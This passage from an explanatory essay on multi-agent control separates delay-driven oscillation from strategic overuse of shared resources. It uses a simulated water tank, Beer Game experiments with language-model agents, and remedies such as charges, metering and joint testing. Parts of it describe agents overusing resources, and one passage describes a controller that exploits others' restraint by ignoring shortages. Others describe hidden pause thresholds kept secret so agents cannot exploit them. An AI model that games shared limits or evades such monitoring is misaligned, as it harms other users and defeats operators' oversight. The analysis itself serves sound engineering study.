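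| **More delay or gain** | Harm appears once the total gain passes a limit | Little change, because taking more still pays | The limit is reached sooner when interests conflict |
| **One owner takes over** | Harm remains until the owner retunes the controllers | Harm ends, because one owner bears the whole cost of overuse | Harm shrinks but may not end |
| **Who gains** | Nobody | Whoever takes more, unless everyone does | Some owners may profit from the swings |
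| **Retuning** | Ends the harm | Leaves it, because the payoffs are the same | May end it |
| **Penalties for overuse** | Leave the harm or worsen it | End it if they exceed the profit from overuse | May replace overuse with swings |

The instability and defection views are claims about what is more likely, so no single case can refute them. Engineers could test them by classifying and counting every incident in a system over several years, instead of choosing famous ones. If almost every incident were clearly instability or clearly defection, that would count against the mixed view.

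The table omits the number of controllers because this number does little to distinguish the harms. Adding controllers raises the total gain and also reduces each owner's share of the damage from overuse.

The period of an oscillation is a more specific clue. Suppose *n* controllers with gain *k* act on readings that are *d* steps old:

next error = present error − *nk* × error *d* steps ago.

At the limit of stability, the error oscillates without growing or shrinking. If it turns through an angle *θ* at each step, then e^(*iθ*) − 1 = −*nk* × e^(−*idθ*). The two sides have the same size if *nk* = 2 sin(*θ*/2) and the same direction if *θ* = 180°/(2*d* + 1). A full turn of 360° therefore takes 4*d* + 2 steps.

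| Age of the readings (steps) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Total gain *nk* must be below** | 2 | 1 | 0.62 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| **Period at the limit (steps)** | 2 | 6 | 10 | 14 | 18 |

If an engineer lengthens the delay and the oscillation's period stays the same, something else determines it. The oscillation may still be an instability, as in the Texas wind farms, where the line's capacitors and inductance determined the frequency.

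### Signs that mislead

Strategic behaviour can also cycle. *Spatial interactions and oscillatory tragedies of the commons* (Lin, 2019) describes a resource for which restraint benefits users when the resource is depleted and defection benefits them when it is plentiful. Users who show restraint spread through the depleted environment and restore it, then defectors take over and deplete it again. Fresher readings of the resource would not remove these incentives. The system also approaches a loop that connects several resting states, so it stays near each of them longer on every round, whereas an oscillation caused by a fixed delay keeps a more regular period.

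An instability can instead end in a steady bad state. A record from the middle of AWS's lease failure would have shown a system at full load completing almost nothing, much like a service overloaded by greedy customers. Engineers can tell the two causes apart by briefly cutting the load. A self-sustaining overload should not return when normal traffic resumes, but customers who benefit from overuse will start again.

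Even lasting overuse can occur without defection. *Not Only the Tragedy of the Commons* describes an experiment in which 83 people, mostly from Norway's fishing industry, each managed a simulated fish stock with exclusive rights, so they had nobody to defect against. They still built 60% too much fishing capacity on average and reduced the stock to 15% below its best level. An investigator who saw only the depleted stock might have blamed competition.

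### An experiment with four cells

A simulation can vary objectives and delay separately, which is rarely possible in a real system. Suppose ten controllers draw from a water tank that receives 100 litres a minute. Each draws 10 litres a minute, plus 4% of any surplus above the target level or minus 4% of any shortfall. The total gain is 0.4, so the tank level should settle if the readings are up to three minutes old, but keep swinging if they are four minutes old.

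Each controller may also add up to one litre a minute to its draw. Each litre drawn is worth 1 to the controller's owner, and each litre missing from the tank lowers every owner's payoff by 0.1 a minute. If one controller adds a litre, the tank settles 2.5 litres low and all ten cut their draws by 0.1 litres. The owner of that controller gains 0.9 from the extra water and loses 0.25 to the shortage, a net gain of 0.65. If all ten add a litre, the tank settles 25 litres low. Each then draws 10 litres, as before, and its owner loses 2.5 a minute to the shortage. These payoffs meet both of Dawes's conditions for a social dilemma.

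The researcher can give the controllers identical objectives by rewarding each with the average payoff of all ten owners, or opposed objectives by rewarding each with its own owner's payoff. The researcher can also vary how long actions take to affect the tank, whereas actions in the 2017 gridworlds took effect immediately.

| | Instability view | Defection view | Mixed view |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Identical objectives, current readings** | Settles at the target | Settles at the target | Settles at the target |
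| **Identical objectives, old readings** | Large losses from swings | Small or brief swings | Swings once the delay is long enough |
| **Opposed objectives, current readings** | Small losses | Settles far below the target | Settles below the target |
| **Opposed objectives, old readings** | Much the same swings as with identical objectives | Much the same shortage as with current readings | Swings begin at a shorter delay than with identical objectives |
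| **Result that would count against the view** | Conflict costs more than delay does at realistic delays | Controllers overuse the tank as much when their objectives are identical | The losses from conflict and delay simply add up |

The mixed view's prediction about shorter delays follows from the benefit owners get when their controllers react strongly. Suppose rain sometimes adds extra water to the tank. The controllers divide it in proportion to their gains, so an owner who doubles its controller's gain raises its share of the rainwater from 10% to 18%. If all ten owners do this, each share returns to 10%, but the total gain rises from 0.4 to 0.8, and the water level then swings even when readings are only two minutes old.

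If the tank fails to settle even when the controllers have identical objectives and current readings, neither conflicting objectives nor measurement delay explains the failure. The controllers' combined gain may be too high, or they may all act alike for some other reason, as the language-model commuters did.

The researcher should also include runs with no readings, because old information can be worse than none. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, hiding the request counts helped agents running Claude Haiku in all six pairs of conditions. In one pair, it raised the share of jobs finished on time from 21% to 62.5%.

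Real equipment also has actuator lag and inertia. A valve might cover only half the remaining distance to its new setting each minute, and a pump might keep turning after its controller switches it off. The researcher would add both effects after the basic runs to see whether they lower the delay at which the swings begin.

If the agents have identical objectives, a fixed delay between decision and action may not need to be tested separately from a measurement delay. Sintes, Bušić and Zhu (2026), in *Structural Equivalence and Learning Dynamics in Delayed Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, proved that the two are equivalent when they are the same length, provided the agents remember their own actions and start with the same information. When both delays are present, their lengths add. But the equivalence concerns which behaviour is possible, not how easily agents learn it. Under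 standard learning methods, the agents had more difficulty learning with delayed actions than with delayed observations. The proof also assumes a shared reward, so the researcher would have to test both kinds of delay where objectives are opposed.

The four cells would show how much harm each cause does in this tank. To learn anything about real infrastructure, the researcher would have to take the delays, gains and payoffs from a real system, because a large enough delay could make instability the main cause of harm, and a large enough reward for overuse could do the same for defection.

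### What researchers have already tried

In the Beer Game, a business-school exercise from the 1960s, players have identical objectives but face delays. A retailer, wholesaler, distributor and factory form a supply chain, and each decides every week how much to order from the next. Shipments usually take two weeks. The players all aim to keep the whole chain's costs low, but a small change in customer demand tends to cause larger swings in orders at each successive stage, which is called the bullwhip effect.

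Some bullwhip effects may involve a conflict of interest. If a supplier rations scarce goods in proportion to orders, a buyer can get more by ordering more than it needs. *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings* (2026) describes an experiment by Croson and Donohue that removed rationing, demand forecasting, batched orders and changing prices, all known causes of the effect. The swings remained, partly because players did not fully count the goods they had already ordered. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) recounts another comparison by Croson and Donohue, in which sharing inventory information reduced the swings but did not eliminate them.

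In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) gave all four roles to language models. Across 30 runs with identical customer demand, the retailer's orders varied little from run to run, while the distributor's and the factory's varied a great deal, and the differences grew over time. Taking the most common of 10 or 100 answers for each order did not help, which suggests that the models had a poor ordering policy and were not just making random slips. For three models, the standard deviation of total cost was between 26% and 52% of the average, so the tank experiment would also need many repetitions in each cell.

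*Draining the Energy Commons*, by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, covers the cell with opposed objectives and current readings. They calculated what a single planner would do under the same rules, and the planner avoided depletion in every condition. That calculation would be useful in all four cells because it distinguishes overuse from unavoidable scarcity. But they did not run the language models with a shared objective.

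*Ripple Effect Protocol* (Chopra, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) came closer to varying both factors. It used the same model, Claude 3 Haiku, in the Beer Game and in Fishbanks, a fishing game with competing goals. But the two games differ in much besides their objectives, so comparing them cannot show the effect of the competing goals.

Other studies supply parts of the method. *Delay-Aware Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative and Competitive Environments* (2020) added delay to both cooperative and competitive games. Pretorius (2020), in *A game-theoretic analysis of networked system control for common-pool resource management*, compared results when learning controllers received different information. Johnson varied scarcity and three other factors one at a time, an approach that could miss the main effect the mixed view predicts, which is that conflict changes the effect of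 delay.

*Cooperator driven oscillation in a time-delayed feedback-evolving game* (2021) provides a mathematical example of such a combined effect. It models a common resource to which cooperators contribute and defectors do not. Delay can make both cooperation and the resource oscillate if each cooperator contributes in proportion to what it receives from the resource, but it does not affect the outcome if each contributes a fixed amount.

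### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| **Joint simulation before connection** | Finds combinations of gain and delay that would be unstable | Needs accurate models of every owner's controllers |
| **Damping** | Makes swings die away | An owner may profit by removing it |
| **Dwell times and rate limits** | Restrict how often or how far a controller can act | Slow the response to real emergencies |
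| **Metering** | Shows who takes how much | Changes nothing unless someone acts on the figures |
| **Penalties and charges** | Make overuse less profitable | Can add gain to the loop |
| **Contracts** | Commit owners to limits or settings | Need monitoring and a way to settle disputes |
| **Market monitoring** | Detects manipulation and collusion | Often acts after the harm has begun |

The first three remedies act mainly on dynamics and the other four mainly on incentives. The division is not strict, because a contract can require damping, as ride-through rules require data centres to wait out a brief fault.

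A simple limit on orders can be very effective. When Long and colleagues gave each Beer Game agent a budget that its orders could not exceed, total costs fell by 25% with GPT-5 mini, 39% with GPT-4o mini and 41% with Llama 4 Maverick. Costs fell by only 3% with Qwen-3 4B, which had already performed well. The cap stopped agents from placing huge orders when they ran out of stock.

Agents can also tell one another how strongly they will react. Chopra and colleagues had Beer Game agents send messages such as an offer to order 15 more units if demand rose by 10%. Sending such a message is close to disclosing a controller's gain. After customer demand doubled, the chain settled within 3 to 4 rounds, compared with more than 10 when agents shared only their orders and reasons. Total cost fell from $7,300 to $4,251, though each setting had only three to five trials.

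Competitors who exchange plans can reduce the bullwhip effect, but they can also fix prices. *MANGO Arena* (2026) simulates a supply chain whose rules separate sharing information for the first purpose from making side deals that hurt customers. A market monitor that banned all communication would prevent both the information sharing and the side deals.

Reid and colleagues suggest usage limits, quotas, pricing and rationing to counter overuse. For destabilising dynamics, they suggest mandatory delays between an agent's decision and the resulting market action, and monitoring that can trigger a pause.

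The proposed mandatory delays would give people time to intervene, but they would also make the loop slower to correct itself. In the tank with readings two minutes old, a total gain of 0.4 is safe. If every decision must wait two minutes before taking effect, the total delay rises to four minutes and the tank begins to swing at the same gain.

Waiting between corrections has the opposite effect. If each controller corrects for one minute and then returns to its normal draw until its readings have caught up, the limit on total gain rises from 0.62 to 2. Dwell times, like the eight-second wait in the 5G arbiter, are safer than decisions that take effect late, as long as the controller does not hold its correction while it waits.

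Reid and colleagues also recommend automatic limits or pauses when total use of a resource passes a threshold, and say these thresholds must be hidden so that agents cannot exploit them. Secrecy is sensible against defection, but an automatic pause is itself a controller, and engineers who don't know when it will act cannot include it in a joint simulation. Whoever operates the pause could run the simulation and keep the threshold private.

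### When the wrong remedy hurts

Suppose the tank's readings are two minutes old and all ten owners ask for an extra litre, so the tank sits 25 litres low. The manager introduces a steep penalty per litre drawn, and the penalty rises with the shortage. Each owner then draws 0.06 litres less for each missing litre. Each owner's controller was already cutting 0.04 litres for each missing litre, so the total response per owner is now 0.10 litres per missing litre.

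The calculated shortage shrinks from 25 litres to 10, but the total gain rises from 0.4 to 1.0, above the limit of 0.62. A small disturbance then grows about tenfold in 16 minutes, at least until the swings carry the tank up to its target and the penalty falls to zero. A milder penalty that keeps the total gain below 0.62 leaves the tank at least 16 litres below its target.

A constant charge of 0.75 on every litre would work better. An owner that asked for an extra litre would get 0.9 more litres, worth 0.25 each after the charge, or 0.225 in total, but would lose 0.25 to the shortage, so it would no longer benefit from asking for more. Because the charge doesn't depend on the tank's level, it adds nothing to the feedback gain. However, the manager would need to know roughly what a litre is worth to the owners, and would have to revise the charge if that changed.

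The steep penalty is even less suitable if nobody is overusing the tank. When the controllers have identical objectives and act on readings four minutes old, the tank's level still swings. A manager who mistook the low points for greed and imposed the penalty would make the swings grow faster.

If a limit on gain isn't enforced, one owner can take advantage of the others' restraint. Suppose the readings are current and engineers have asked all ten owners to keep their gain at 0.04. Nine comply and one raises its gain to 0.4. That owner now gets 53% of any rainwater (0.4/0.76). It would also absorb 53% of any shortage, but it can program its controller to ignore shortages. Because the total gain is only 0.76, the tank stays stable and there is no oscillation to alert the others.

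A controller can exploit a dwell time in a similar way, by taking the surplus while the others wait. Controllers therefore need meters wherever an owner could profit by breaking the limits on gain and timing. The meters have to record how each controller responds as well as its monthly draw, because a controller could take most of the surplus on a few rainy days without its monthly total looking unusual.

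### Who should test the combined system

When one organisation runs every controller, Reid and colleagues recommend starting with a few agents in a closed test environment and adding complexity gradually. They also suggest introducing faults, including delayed responses and contradictory data. Testing with delayed responses is particularly useful here because it can show how close the system is to oscillating.

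When several organisations share a system under common rules, none of them can test the whole system, because each one's controllers are hidden from the others. Reid and colleagues propose that the shared agreement require joint tests and that the participants have a common place to run them. Without one, a company can test its agents against imitations of the others' agents or copies of its own. Copies could reveal that the total gain is too high, but they might miss a clash between different designs. In open environments, where agents interact with unknown agents on the public internet, nobody has the authority to require a joint test.

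Reid and colleagues identify who could act in each setting, but they do not recommend policy and leave legal questions to legal scholars and regulators. Their framework therefore does not settle who should be legally responsible.

The operator of the shared system is usually the best choice to run the tests, because it can refuse to connect a controller whose owner won't supply a model, and it sees effects that no single owner can. AEMO did this in West Murray. Individual owners, such as those of the four plants that share a weak line, might skimp on the tests. The operator could charge owners who want to connect for the tests.

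But the operator's own actions may contribute to the instability. Sellers' pricing agents react to an online marketplace's ranking algorithm, and a grid operator switches lines and reactors that affect the voltage. In such cases an independent body should at least review the tests. Ford's two cloud loops are a harder case, because neither company can see the other's loop. One of them, or a third party, would need the right to inspect both.

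Tests of the combined system go out of date, so the party responsible would have to repeat them after any significant change in gain, timing or the number of controllers. It would also need records from all the owners, timestamped by synchronised clocks, to compare the period of an oscillation with the loop delay or see who first took more. Reid and colleagues propose a shared log in which each participant signs the record of its own agents' actions. Investigators could then hold each participant to its record, although a signature doesn't prove that the record is true.
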